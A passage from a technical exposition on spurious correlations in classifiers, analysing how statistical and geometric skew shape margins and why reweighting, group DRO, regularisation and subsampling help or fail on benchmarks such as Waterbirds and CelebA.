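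In real data, core features vary in strength, so some test examples have a weaker core signal than any training example. For those, even a modest weight on the background could decide the prediction. On the four points, however, the skew alone makes the classifier rely on the background, but it still classifies every point correctly.

### How the margins move early in training

A stronger background can make the minority margin fall at first. For general $B$ and the exponential loss, the margin initially changes at a rate of $1-B^2(2p-1)$, where the 1 comes from the core weight and the rest from the spurious weight. With $B=2$ and $p=0.9$ the rate is $-2.2$, so training begins by making the classifier wrong on the minority. Solving the equations for this case shows that the minority margin reaches a minimum of about $-0.43$ at $t\approx0.7$ and becomes positive at $t\approx3.1$.

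Making the background even stronger barely prolongs the error. If $B$ is very large, the spurious output $Bw_s$ rises almost at once to its limit of $\tfrac12\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The core weight then grows as $\ln\!\big(1+2\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,t\big)$, and the minority margin turns positive when the core weight exceeds the spurious output, at $t\approx3.3$ for $p=0.9$.

The error on the minority lasts longer when the minority is rarer. It lasts until $t\approx45$ for $p=0.99$ and until $t\approx480$ for $p=0.999$, which is roughly $1/(2(1-p))$. Without noise features to memorise, the classifier always recovers, and its remaining reliance on the background then fades at the logarithmic rate.

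*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* gives a similar account for very wide neural networks. Fazla and Hashemi assume that separate parts of the network process the core and spurious features, with strengths $\beta_c$ and $\beta_s$. They train with the logistic loss and average over random starting weights, so the expected margin of every example starts at zero. The initial speeds of the expected margins are

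$$\text{majority: }\;\frac{\beta_c+\beta_s(2p-1)}{2},\qquad \text{minority: }\;\frac{\beta_c-\beta_s(2p-1)}{2}.$$

If $\beta_s(2p-1)>\beta_c$, the minority margin is negative for some time, and the minority's loss rises above its starting value of $\ln 2$ while the majority's falls. At the 95% majority share of Waterbirds, this happens if the background is more than about 11% stronger than the bird. At a 75% share, the background must be more than twice as strong.

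The four points fit into this model with $\beta_c=1$ and $\beta_s=B^2$. When $B=1$, the condition becomes $2p-1>1$, which is impossible, so the minority margin never becomes negative. The theorem therefore covers tasks where the background is the stronger signal as well as the more frequent one, and statistical skew alone doesn't meet its condition.

Fazla and Hashemi also use a linear approximation to calculate how the speeds first change. The majority margin always slows down, because correctly classified examples contribute smaller gradients. The minority margin can curve upward if the spurious feature is strong enough, because misclassified examples contribute larger ones. In a version where each example has its own feature strengths, a minority example's loss may fall from the start if its core feature is strong or its background is weak, so some waterbirds on land could be easy from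 the beginning.

They tested the condition on a linear model with two inputs, $\beta_c y$ and $\beta_s a$, where $a=\pm1$ is the spurious attribute. The highest loss among minority examples changed around the predicted threshold. But in a linear model, the strengths in the theorem correspond to the squares of these input scales, so the threshold should be $\beta_s^2(2p-1)=\beta_c^2$. The two thresholds are close when the majority share is large. At 95%, the required ratio $\beta_s/\beta_c$ is 1.11 with unsquared scales and 1.05 with squared scales. At 75%, the ratios are 2 and 1.41. The experiment supports the general pattern better than the exact threshold.

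In an experiment on Waterbirds, a ResNet-50 was shown the birds and the backgrounds separately during training. For landbirds on land, its output settled much faster for the background alone than for the bird alone. This fits the theory but doesn't separate the effect of frequency from the effect of strength. A bird cut out of its scene is also an unusual input for the network.

The margins behave differently in the network that LaBonte and Muthukumar analysed, where the core feature is the XOR of two coordinates. Early in training, the network relies only on the spurious coordinate, so majority and minority examples have margins of roughly equal size and opposite sign. The spurious weights grow until this size reaches $\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the minority's share, or about 2.2 for a 10% minority. The gradients from the two groups cancel at this value, which is the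 same log-odds as in the four-point solution.

If the minority is large enough for training to reach this point, the spurious weights can overshoot it and then shrink. This gives the XOR feature a chance to grow, which is probably why the network eventually learned it in the simulations with a larger minority. For an idealised single neuron, the core weight then grows exponentially at the rate

$$2\lambda(1-\lambda)\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda},$$

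which is 0.40 for a 10% minority and 0.09 for a 1% minority. So a rare minority delays recovery here too. But XOR is harder to learn than the spurious coordinate, so imbalance isn't the only cause of the delay.

### Duplicating the majority

Both skews may affect any network trained on an ordinary imbalanced dataset. To isolate statistical skew, Nagarajan and colleagues built pairs of datasets that differed only in how many copies of the majority examples they contained.

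The first pair of datasets used 30,000 MNIST digits, again divided into 0–4 and 5–9. The spurious feature was a second colour channel whose pixels were either all on or all off. The control set included each digit twice, once with the channel setting that matched its class and once with the other. Its 60,000 examples therefore formed two equal groups with identical digits, so it had neither skew. The larger set added copies of majority examples until the groups were in a ratio of 10 to 1, for a total of 330,000 examples. This created a statistical skew but still no geometric one.

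They trained a fully connected network on each set and tested it with brighter or darker versions of the second channel, placing all the test examples in one group at a time. The network trained on the skewed set lost more accuracy under these shifts, whether the channel's brightness in training was 0.1 or 1. Too little training probably doesn't explain the difference. Both networks trained for 50 passes through their data, so with equal batch sizes the one trained on the skewed set took 5.5 times as many steps.

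The second pair reused the CIFAR10 task in which each class has its own line pattern. Nagarajan and colleagues started with 5,000 photographs and made ten copies of each, one with each pattern. In this control set of 50,000 images, the pattern was unrelated to the class. They then added 405,000 copies of the images whose pattern matched the class, for a total of 455,000.

The paper describes the result as another 10:1 split, but the ratio is about 9.1:1. The 5,000 matching images in the control set plus 405,000 copies make 410,000, against 45,000 images that don't match. The difference is too small to affect the conclusion.

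A ResNet trained on the skewed set was again less robust to changes in the lines than one trained on the control set. (One sentence in the paper's appendix has this backwards, but the main text and the rest of the appendix agree.) Accuracy was low overall because both sets contained only 5,000 different photographs.

These experiments are good evidence that frequency alone affects how much a network relies on a spurious feature, since the two sets in each pair contain the same distinct images. But even the ResNet trained on the CIFAR10 control set, which had neither skew, wasn't completely robust to changes in the lines. Nagarajan and colleagues suspect other causes specific to how neural networks learn.

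### Both skews in one dataset

Nagarajan and colleagues demonstrated both skews with linear classifiers on a small table of health data. The data come from *Dataset for estimation of obesity levels based on eating habits* (Mendoza Palechor and de la Hoz Manotas, 2019) and contain 2,111 records from Mexico, Peru and Colombia. Each record describes a person's body, habits and usual means of transport, and has one of seven labels from insufficient weight to the most severe type of obesity. Only 23% of the records come from real people. The creators generated the rest with SMOTE, which interpolates between similar records.

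Nagarajan and colleagues put the lowest three obesity levels in one class and the highest three in the other, and dropped the middle level. This makes the task very easy, partly because it leaves a gap between the classes. *Prediction of obesity levels based on physical activity and eating habits* (2025) also explains that the obesity level follows from the body mass index, which is weight divided by height squared, and the features include both height and weight.

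The spurious attribute was the use of public transport. In the original data it had almost no correlation with the label, matching it in about 47% of the records. The max-margin classifier gave this attribute only 0.008 of the weight norm and classified every test example correctly.

A biased training set with 581 majority examples, where public transport agreed with the label, and 10 minority examples created a geometric skew. The max-margin classifier for this set gave public transport 0.12 of the weight norm, about 15 times as much as before. Its test accuracy was 99.5% on the majority but 57.2% on the minority. The growth of the norm on this dataset can explain the failure, but slow convergence can't, because this was the max-margin classifier.

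The share of 0.12, which seems small for such a large drop in accuracy, may understate the classifier's reliance on the public transport feature, because the data encode each person's means of transport as five yes-or-no features. Someone who doesn't use public transport must have one of the other four switched on, such as the one for travelling by car. The classifier can therefore get part of the same information from features that Nagarajan and colleagues counted as core. Strictly speaking, this also breaks their third constraint, that the core and spurious features be independent given the label.

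To test statistical skew, they gave both groups the same number of distinct examples, then duplicated majority examples to produce two training sets of 500 examples each, with majority shares of 75% and 85%. The max-margin classifier put almost no weight on public transport in either case. They then trained a linear classifier with the logistic loss for up to 10,000 epochs, or passes through the data, far more than it needed to classify every training example correctly. The share of the weight on public transport fell towards its final value very slowly, and more slowly for the 85% majority.

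The four-point formula may explain why 10,000 epochs weren't enough. With batches of 32 examples, an epoch takes about 16 steps, and the learning rate was 0.01, so the whole run corresponds to $t\approx1{,}600$. At that time, the formula still gives a ratio of spurious weight to core weight of about 0.08 for a 75% majority and 0.12 for an 85% majority.

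## Why reweighting removes the statistical skew and leaves the geometric one

Since statistical skew is an imbalance in how much weight the groups have in the loss, the obvious remedy is to change those weights. Reweighting multiplies the loss of each example by a number $q_i$, which is larger for minority examples:

$$\hat L_q(w)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i\,\ell(w;x_i,y_i)$$

Reweighting usually gives every group the same total weight. On Waterbirds, each landbird on land gets a weight of 0.34 and each waterbird on land gets 21.4, about 62 times as much.

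Oversampling instead draws minority examples more often. If it draws example $i$ with probability proportional to $q_i$, the expected gradient points in the same direction as under reweighting. The two methods differ in how noisy their steps are. A random batch of 32 Waterbirds images contains a waterbird on land only about a third of the time, so under reweighting this group affects the gradient rarely but strongly. Oversampling puts about eight such images in every batch.

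### Balanced weights on the four points

On the four points, balanced weights completely remove the reliance on the background. A majority point and a minority point have the same core value, so they have the same margin while the spurious weight is zero. Their gradients on the spurious weight are then equal in size and opposite in sign. If the two groups have the same total weight in the loss, these gradients cancel and the spurious weight stays at exactly zero throughout training. With the exponential loss, the core weight grows as $\ln(1+t)$. Without reweighting, the ratio of spurious weight to core weight was still 0.17 at $t=1{,}000$ with a 90% majority.

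The same argument works for any easy task in which the core features have the same distribution in both training groups, because the pushes still cancel on average. It also works for any loss that depends only on the margin.

Reweighting helps even if it starts late. Suppose training on the four points (with $B=1$) runs without reweighting until $t=1{,}000$, when the spurious weight is 1.10, and then switches to balanced weights. The margin formulas give a spurious weight of 0.42 after another 1,000 units of time and 0.07 after another 10,000. Without the switch, it would stay at 1.10.

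Upweighting minority examples too much makes the classifier rely on the spurious feature in the opposite direction. With a 90% majority and a weight of 1,000 on each minority example, the minority dominates the loss and the classifier's spurious weight tends to $-2.36$. The classifier then associates waterbirds with land until its core weight grows large enough to outweigh the spurious one.

The duplication experiments of Nagarajan and colleagues support this for neural networks, because reweighting exactly undoes the duplication of majority images in the balanced dataset. Weighting each copy by one over the image's number of copies gives the same loss as the balanced dataset, up to a constant factor.

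### A weight of 1,000 that makes no difference in the end

In the worked example of geometric skew, majority points have the features $(y,2y)$ and minority points have $(4y,-2y)$. The max-margin classifier is $(0.4,0.3)$, which misclassifies the point $(y,-2y)$. Now suppose the training set has 1,000 majority points for each minority point, and we weight each minority point by 1,000 so that the groups count equally.

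The max-margin classifier stays the same, because the weight multiplies an example's loss and doesn't enter the constraints on its margin. With the exponential loss, we can also see directly why the weight stops mattering:

$$1000\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-6.9)}$$

Multiplying the minority's loss by 1,000 is the same as subtracting 6.9 from its margin, so the minority ends up with a margin 6.9 higher than it would have had. But all the margins grow without limit, so this fixed difference has less and less effect on the direction of the weights.

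This example has an exact solution, because $(1,2)$ and $(4,-2)$ are perpendicular and each group's push leaves the other group's margin unchanged. Let $Q_+$ and $Q_-$ be the shares of the majority and the minority in the reweighted loss. Continuous gradient descent from zero gives

$$m_+=\ln(1+5Q_+t),\qquad m_-=\ln(1+20Q_-t),$$

$$w_c=\frac{m_++m_-}{5},\qquad w_s=\frac{4m_+-m_-}{10}.$$

The table shows the ratio $w_s/w_c$ with and without the weight.

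| Time $t$ | No weights | Weight of 1,000 on the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.97 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 1.89 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 1.34 | 0.65 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.02 | 0.69 |
| Limit | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Both columns approach 0.75, but from opposite sides. The classifier gets the point $(y,-2y)$ right only while the ratio is below 0.5. Without weights, it gets this point wrong from the start. With balanced weights, the first step puts nothing on the background, and the classifier gets the point right until $t\approx5.3$. After that, the geometric skew causes it to get the point wrong. Its training accuracy is 100% throughout, so training accuracy doesn't reveal the change.

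### Four premises

For a linear classifier trained by gradient descent, the weights have no effect on the final direction if four things are true:

1. The model separates the training data.
2. The loss has an exponential tail.
3. Training runs to convergence.
4. Regularisation is negligible.

*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2022) gives a short proof for whole-number weights. Giving an example a weight of 5 is the same as including five copies of it. Copies don't change the max-margin classifier, so by the theorem of Soudry and colleagues, training converges to the same limit with or without the weights.

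Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, prove it for any positive weights and also bound how far training is from the limit. If the weights lie between $1/M$ and $M$ before we rescale them to sum to 1, the distance between the current direction and the max-margin direction is at most of order

$$\frac{\log n+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*\,\|\,q)+M}{\gamma^*\log t}.$$

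Here $\gamma^*$ is the largest achievable margin for weights of norm 1, $p^*$ gives the proportions in which the training examples combine to form the max-margin classifier, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the weights $q$ differ from $p^*$. The weights $q$ therefore affect how fast training approaches the limit but not the limit itself. Xu and colleagues conclude that good weights are larger for examples close to the boundary.

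That advice can be wrong for minority groups, because slow convergence can be an advantage when there is geometric skew. In the worked example, $(0.4,0.3)$ equals $0.2\,(1,2)+0.05\,(4,-2)$, so $p^*$ gives 80% of the weight to the majority. With these weights, $m_+$ and $m_-$ are always equal, and the classifier has its final direction from the first step. It converges as fast as possible, but the final classifier relies on the background.

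### When the model can't fit everything

If no classifier in the model class separates the training data, the loss has a minimum at finite weights, and reweighting the examples moves that minimum. This is why small models benefited from reweighting in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments.

A dataset can also be only partly separable. Xu and colleagues split such a dataset into its largest separable subset and the remaining examples. In the directions spanned by the remaining examples, the classifier's component converges to the minimum of the weighted loss, so it depends on the example weights. The other component grows without limit in a direction that does not depend on those weights.

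Last-layer retraining, which keeps a network's features and fits a new final layer on held-out data, often falls into the non-separable case. In *Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, 2025), the theory covers two classes of Gaussian data with $d$ features and $n$ examples, where $d$ is smaller than $n$ but of similar size. The aim is to minimise the higher of the two class errors under the squared loss. If the minority class has share $\pi$, the usual weight on its examples is $(1-\pi)/\pi$. The optimal weight is larger:

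$$\rho=\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}+\left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}-1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi-\delta},\qquad\delta=\frac dn$$

For a 20% minority and $\delta=0.2$, the usual weight is 4 and the optimal one is 7. For a 10% minority and $\delta=0.15$, the weights are 9 and 33. The extra weight compensates for overfitting. With few examples per feature, the classifier partly memorises the minority examples, so their training loss understates the error on new ones.

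The formula holds only if $\delta<2\pi$, meaning the number of features is less than twice the number of minority examples. Beyond that point, no finite weight makes the two class errors equal, and increasing the weight always helps the minority class. Reweighting therefore starts to become less effective before the model has enough features to fit all the training examples.

Correcting the usual weight can change it a lot while reducing the error only a little. For the first case, with class means two standard deviations from the origin, solving the equations of Stromberg and colleagues gives a worst-class error of 9.4% without weights, 5.7% with the usual weight of 4, and 5.5% with a weight of 7. On real images, the optimal weight also grew as the retraining set shrank, but applying the formula required an "effective" number of features, which was only 3 for a hair-texture task on CelebA.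 The theory and experiments concern unequal classes rather than groups with different backgrounds, so the formula may not apply to Waterbirds.

### Losses with a heavier tail

Wang and colleagues keep the other three premises and change the loss. Their loss decays as a power of the margin, for example as $1/m$ for margins $m$ above 1, so a weight never becomes negligible as the norm grows. They prove that on separable data gradient descent tends to the direction that solves

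$$\min_{\|w\|=1}\;\sum_i\frac{q_i}{\big(y_i\,(w\cdot x_i)\big)^{\alpha}}\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,(w\cdot x_i)>0\;\text{ for every }i,$$

where $\alpha$ is the power. The weights $q_i$ are part of this problem, unlike in the max-margin problem.

In the worked example with a thousand majority points per minority point and $\alpha=1$, the limiting ratio $w_s/w_c$ is 1.66 without weights. This is much worse than the 0.75 of the exponential loss, because a heavier tail also makes the limit sensitive to the original imbalance. Weighting each minority point by 1,000 balances the groups and lowers the ratio to 0.47, just low enough to classify $(y,-2y)$ correctly. Balancing the groups doesn't bring the ratio to zero because the minority points have larger margins and therefore each contribute less to the gradient. With a weight of 16,000 the ratio is exactly zero, so the classifier ignores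 the background.

Wang and colleagues also find that the best weight exceeds the balanced one. They analyse two classes in very many dimensions, with the majority $\tau$ times as large as the minority. Their theorem uses a weight of about $\tau^3$ for $\alpha=1$, which is 1,000 for a ratio of 10 to 1. The cube comes from memorisation, because in so many dimensions an example with weight $q$ and margin $m$ mostly raises its own margin. It does so at a rate proportional to $q/m^2$, so the margin grows like $q^{1/3}$. The example's contribution to the classifier also grows like $q^{1/3}$, so a minority example needs a weight of $\tau^3$ to contribute as much as $\tau$ majority examples.

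With this weight, the test error tends to zero in settings where the max-margin classifier's error is at least 1/8. But the rule depends on the data being high-dimensional. In the two-feature example, it would give a weight of a billion, and the classifier would rely on the background in the wrong direction.

The experiments used no regularisation and continued training the networks after they reached 100% training accuracy. One dataset had ten cats for every dog, and the other was a 2% sample of CelebA with only 33 images in its smallest group. On both, the weighted polynomial loss gave higher test accuracy than the weighted cross-entropy loss, by up to 9%. Raising the weights to a higher power increased accuracy further for the polynomial loss but did little for cross-entropy, as the theory predicts.

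Weights also become irrelevant under the squared loss, which has no exponential tail, when there are more features than examples. Gradient descent from zero then reaches zero loss on every example, whatever positive weights the examples have, and always ends at the solution of smallest norm. The polynomial loss changes the balance between examples that all still produce some gradient.

### Stopping before convergence

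Weights can matter a great deal early in training even if they don't affect the limit. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2019) trained a convolutional network to distinguish 5,000 cats from 5,000 dogs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early on, the weights strongly affected the share of test images that the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, that share had no clear relation to the weights.

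The trained networks also agreed on individual images. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models, each a majority vote over nine random seeds, gave a test image the same label. Among single networks with the same weighting but different seeds, 78% agreed. The weighting therefore seems to have mattered no more than the random seed. It still made little difference when 5% of the training labels in each class were wrong, which the network could still fit.

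The effect of the weights began to fade only long after training accuracy had reached 100%. For BERT on a task of recognising paraphrases, the predictions of the most unevenly weighted models took over 100 epochs to settle, whereas people usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. A ResNet with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, still responded to the weights after 1,000 epochs. Without batch normalisation, it behaved like the other networks. Byrd and Lipton don't have a firm explanation for the difference.

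Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, studied the early phase of training in a small network that learned four MNIST digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. With the ordinary loss, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40 and common digits from rare ones by step 150, but it could not tell the two rare digits apart until step 183. With reweighting, it improved on all four digits together and had learned them by step 70.

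To explain this, they replace the network's features with a free vector for each training example and use the squared loss. Training then learns each distinction between classes separately, at a time inversely proportional to a number $\sigma$, which is larger for distinctions that involve more examples. If the common classes are $R$ times as large as the rare ones, their $\sigma$ is $\sqrt R$ times as large. The delay between the first and last distinctions, as a multiple of the first learning time, is

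$$\sqrt R-1\;\text{ without weights},\qquad \frac{\sqrt{2(R+1)}}{\sqrt R+1}-1\;\text{ with weights}.$$

For $R=10$, the delay is 2.16 without weights and 0.13 with them. With weights, it is never more than 0.41, whatever the imbalance. The final solution is the same with or without weights.

The model correctly predicts the order of events but not their exact timing. In the experiment without weights, the delay between steps 40 and 183 was 3.6 times the first learning time, while the model predicts 2.16 times. The theory also uses weights inversely proportional to the square root of class size, whereas the experiment used weights inversely proportional to class size.

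Like the experiments of Byrd and Lipton, this is about class imbalance, not group imbalance. All the rare digits in a class look like ordinary digits, and no background misleads the network. Under a spurious correlation, balanced weights also help early in training by stopping the first steps from favouring the background. This is why the classifier in the worked example gets the point $(y,-2y)$ right until $t\approx5.3$.

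### Regularisation and group DRO

An L2 penalty, the same penalty as in ridge regression, keeps the margins from growing without limit. The fixed difference that a weight makes to a margin then stays important. If we add $\frac\lambda2\|w\|^2$ to the balanced loss in the worked example, the minimum satisfies

$$m_+e^{m_+}=\frac{2.5}{\lambda},\qquad m_-e^{m_-}=\frac{10}{\lambda}.$$

The ratio $w_s/w_c$ is 0.39 for $\lambda=1$, 0.53 for $\lambda=0.1$ and 0.66 for $\lambda=0.0001$. As $\lambda$ goes to zero, it tends to 0.75, the max-margin classifier's ratio. The classifier gets $(y,-2y)$ right only if $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.18.

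The penalty works only together with the weights. Without them, the ratio at $\lambda=1$ is 1.96, which is worse than with no penalty, because the majority dominates the loss when the norm is small.

Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty restored part of the effect of weighting examples, while dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. This fits the theory, because dropout doesn't prevent the network's weights from growing. They also point out that the effect of a given example weight depends on the strength of the penalty, and that there is no principled way to choose the penalty that gives the intended correction.

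The best-known reweighting method is group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss:

$$\min_w\max_g\hat L_g(w)$$

Training keeps a weight for each group, multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the group's current loss, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. Groups with a high loss therefore gain weight.

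In their 2019 paper, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues found that group DRO needed strong regularisation to work well. Without it, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 41.1%, the same as for ERM. With a strong L2 penalty, group DRO reached 86.7%, while ERM reached only 37.8%. Early stopping gave similar gains. On Waterbirds, group DRO still improved worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 76.9% without a strong penalty. Adding one raised group DRO to 84.6% but lowered ERM to 21.3%. The worked example shows the same pattern, in which a penalty helps when the loss is weighted and hurts when it isn't.

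Yet group DRO would fail on the worked example, whatever the penalty. Each group there has only one kind of point, so for a given norm, minimising the highest group loss maximises the smaller of the two margins. The solution therefore points in the max-margin direction, $(0.4,0.3)$. Group DRO would even give 80% of the weight to the majority, because the minority is easier to fit.

So group DRO helps only if the minority group has the higher training loss. It does early in training, or when a strong penalty keeps the network from fitting every image of a waterbird on land. Once the network has memorised those images, their training loss is as low as the other groups' and no longer reflects the error on new images of waterbirds on land.

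### Adaptive weights and nonlinear networks

Group DRO changes its weights during training, but the same argument applies if every weight stays between $1/M$ and $M$. Such weights can shift a margin by at most a fixed amount at any time, while the margins grow without limit. In *Understanding why generalized reweighting does not improve over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) proved that overparameterised models end up close to the ERM solution when trained with a broad class of methods that keep updating their weights, including group DRO. A small amount of regularisation doesn't change this if the model still fits the training data nearly as well.

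Xu and colleagues prove a weaker result for nonlinear networks. They consider homogeneous networks that can separate the data and that minimise the weighted loss plus a penalty. As the penalty goes to zero, the smallest training margin, relative to the norm, approaches its largest possible value, whatever the loss weights.

This shows only that networks trained with different example weights reach the same margin. They could still make different predictions, because a linear problem has only one max-margin classifier, but two different networks could both achieve the maximum margin, and the example weights might determine which one training finds. The result also concerns the global minimum, which gradient descent may not reach. The agreement between networks in Byrd and Lipton's experiments is therefore important evidence that the linear theory carries over, though those experiments used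 balanced classes and no planted spurious attribute.

Xu and colleagues also consider training the weights jointly with the classifier. They conjecture that the weights first favour examples with small margins and then all drift to the same constant. In a small experiment, the learned weights did flatten out in this way.

### Reweighting methods that do well on benchmarks

One might object that reweighting methods perform well on the benchmarks where the theory predicts failure. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. The first four rows come from *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (Qiao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which proposes GSR. The last row is POTER, a method from Jo and colleagues.

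| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Premise that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ERM | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 | – |
| Group-balanced sampling | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 | Probably convergence |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 70.0 | Convergence or negligible regularisation |
| GSR | 92.9 | 87.0 | 78.5 | 71.7 | Negligible regularisation |
| POTER | 90.9 | 90.4 | – | 71.0 | Probably convergence |

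These results don't contradict the theory, because a method only has to break one of its premises for the weights to matter. The simplest case is group-balanced sampling, a plain form of oversampling. Group labels were available for the validation data, and using them to choose the best checkpoint is a form of early stopping. On the two text datasets, fine-tuning may be short enough to break the convergence premise even if no one deliberately stops early.

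GSR breaks the regularisation premise by design. It first trains a network by ERM on most of the training set, for example 90%. It then fits a new last layer on the remaining examples, using cross-entropy with an L2 penalty and a separate weight for each example. To choose the weights, it calculates how a small increase in each one would change the loss of each group in a separate, group-labelled target set:

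$$-\nabla\hat L_{\text{target}}^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_i$$

Here $\nabla\ell_i$ is the gradient of example $i$'s loss at the optimal last layer, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training objective at the same point. GSR raises the example weights that would most reduce the loss on the groups the classifier does poorly on, then refits the last layer and repeats.

This calculation needs the penalty because, without one, separable data has no optimal last layer at which to evaluate the formula. Qiao and colleagues hold out fresh examples because changing the weights of examples the network had already fitted would make little difference to the last layer. GSR also avoids the flattening that Xu and colleagues describe, because it chooses its weights to minimise the loss on the target set rather than on the examples being weighted.

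The total learned weight differed between groups in the best models, and examples in the same group had very different weights. When Qiao and colleagues mislabelled up to 40% of the held-out examples, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell only slightly, since nearly all the mislabelled minority examples received weights close to zero. Leaving out $H$ reduced the average worst-group accuracy over the four datasets from 82.5% to 79.4%. So the choice of weights matters once regularisation allows them to have an effect.

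POTER is harder to classify. It compares the training images with a small, group-labelled reference set made up mostly of minority examples, and gives larger weights to images that resemble the reference images of their class. It then trains the whole network once on the reweighted loss. On Waterbirds, the average weights are close to the balanced ones for landbirds but only half as large for waterbirds on land:

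| Group | Balanced weight | Average POTER weight |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Landbird on water | 6.5 | 6.3 |
| Waterbird on land | 21.4 | 10.2 |
| Waterbird on water | 1.1 | 1.9 |

POTER therefore leaves some statistical skew among the waterbirds, where images with water backgrounds still have more than three times the total weight of those with land backgrounds. If all four premises held and the linear theory carried over fully, its network would also eventually make the same predictions as ERM. But its worst-group accuracy is 90.9%, against 62.6% for the ERM baseline in the same comparison, so at least one of these conditions fails. Early stopping is the most likely reason, because the method has group-labelled validation data that can show when worst-group accuracy starts to fall.

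## Changing the geometry: subsampling, group margins and uniform margins

The max-margin classifier depends on which distinct examples are in the training set and how large a margin each must have. Loss weights change neither, so they can't remove a geometric skew. Discarding majority examples, adding new minority examples or requiring larger margins on minority examples can all change the classifier that training converges to. A loss that rises again once a margin gets too large can also change it.

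### Discarding majority examples

Subsampling discards random examples from the larger groups until every group is as small as the smallest one. On the standard benchmarks, this removes most of the training data:

| Dataset | Smallest group | Examples kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 1,387 | 5,548 | 3.4% |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 224 | 4.7% |
| MultiNLI | 1,521 | 9,126 | 4.4% |
| CivilComments (four groups) | 12,731 | 50,924 | 18.9% |

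In their 2020 paper, Sagawa and colleagues trained a large network on the 3.4% of CelebA that remained after subsampling and got a worst-group error of 15.1%. Their best reweighted network, a small one trained on all the data, had a worst-group error about ten points higher. With subsampling, larger models did better both on the worst group and on average. But the large subsampled network got 11.1% of all test faces wrong, about twice the usual error of plain ERM on CelebA.

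The earlier example with 1% hard images shows why subsampling works. With a thousand majority images and ten minority images, usually only the majority included hard ones (core value $y$ instead of $4y$), and the max-margin classifier was $(0.4,0.3)$. Subsampling leaves ten images in each group. About 82% of the time, neither group then includes a hard image, which leaves only the points $(4y,2y)$ and $(4y,-2y)$. The max-margin classifier for these is $(0.25,0)$, which gives the background no weight. It also classifies hard images correctly, although its training set had none.

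Subsampling helps only if it removes the examples that make the majority hard to fit. If every majority image has the core value $y$, any subsample still contains the point $(y,2y)$, and the classifier remains $(0.4,0.3)$.

When classifiers memorise through noise, every example adds to the norm, so discarding any of them helps. If the norm grows as the square root of the number of examples, subsampling with a 5% minority raises $k$ from 0.22 to 0.71. $k$ stays below 1 because fitting two groups still takes a larger norm than fitting one. But the upper bound on the spurious weight falls from about 3.5 to 0.41, and with equal groups, using the background in either direction gives the max-margin classifier no systematic advantage.

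### The role of the tails

*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) explains when a larger group is harder to fit. In its model, the four groups are round clouds of points with the same distribution around different centres, which lie at $\pm\mu$ along the core direction and $\pm\psi$ along the spurious one. The max-margin boundary is equally far from the convex hulls of the two classes, so it depends only on the outermost points.

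The distance of these points from the centre depends on the tails of the distribution. The largest of $n$ Gaussian values is roughly $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ standard deviations from the centre, which is 2.8 for 56 values and 4.0 for 3,498. A uniform distribution has an endpoint, and the largest value in both samples will be close to it.

We can estimate the effect by treating the clouds as discs with radii $R_{\text{maj}}$ and $R_{\min}$. If the classifier's weight vector makes an angle $\theta$ with the core direction, the discs' distances from the boundary are

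$$\mu\cos\theta+\psi\sin\theta-R_{\text{maj}}\quad\text{and}\quad \mu\cos\theta-\psi\sin\theta-R_{\min}.$$

The max-margin classifier makes them equal, which gives

$$\sin\theta=\frac{R_{\text{maj}}-R_{\min}}{2\psi},$$

unless this would tilt the classifier further than the line joining the two majority centres. Discs of the same size give $\theta=0$. If the radii differ by at least $2\psi$, the minority disc lies entirely inside the majority disc and has no influence on the boundary.

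Chaudhuri and colleagues prove results for both extremes. When the majority cloud is large enough to contain the minority cloud, ERM converges to the classifier it would have learned with no minority examples, and subsampling has a lower worst-group error with high probability. When the difference in radius becomes negligible compared with $\psi$, as it does for uniform distributions, ERM converges to the core-only classifier. This gives a condition that Nagarajan and colleagues left open when they assumed that the norm grows.

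The theorem shows which method does better, but the difference can be tiny. In the paper's Gaussian example, with a million examples in each majority group and a thousand in each minority group, the theorem covers spurious weights only up to about 12% of the core weight. The classes must also move apart as the sample grows, so that the data stay separable. In this example, their centres are more than six standard deviations from the core-only boundary, and both methods would misclassify fewer than one new minority example in a billion.

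The experiments show much larger effects. Chaudhuri and colleagues refitted the last layer of fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks on a balanced subsample. Worst-group accuracy rose from 63% to 88% on Waterbirds and from 36% to 83% on CelebA. The gains were about the same when they reduced the network's 2,048 features to the four directions with the most variance. A linear classifier on four features can hardly memorise thousands of images, so memorisation can't explain the whole gain. The features also had visible tails. But subsampling balances the loss as well as the geometry, so the results don't show which skew mattered more.

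### Subsampling compared with reweighting

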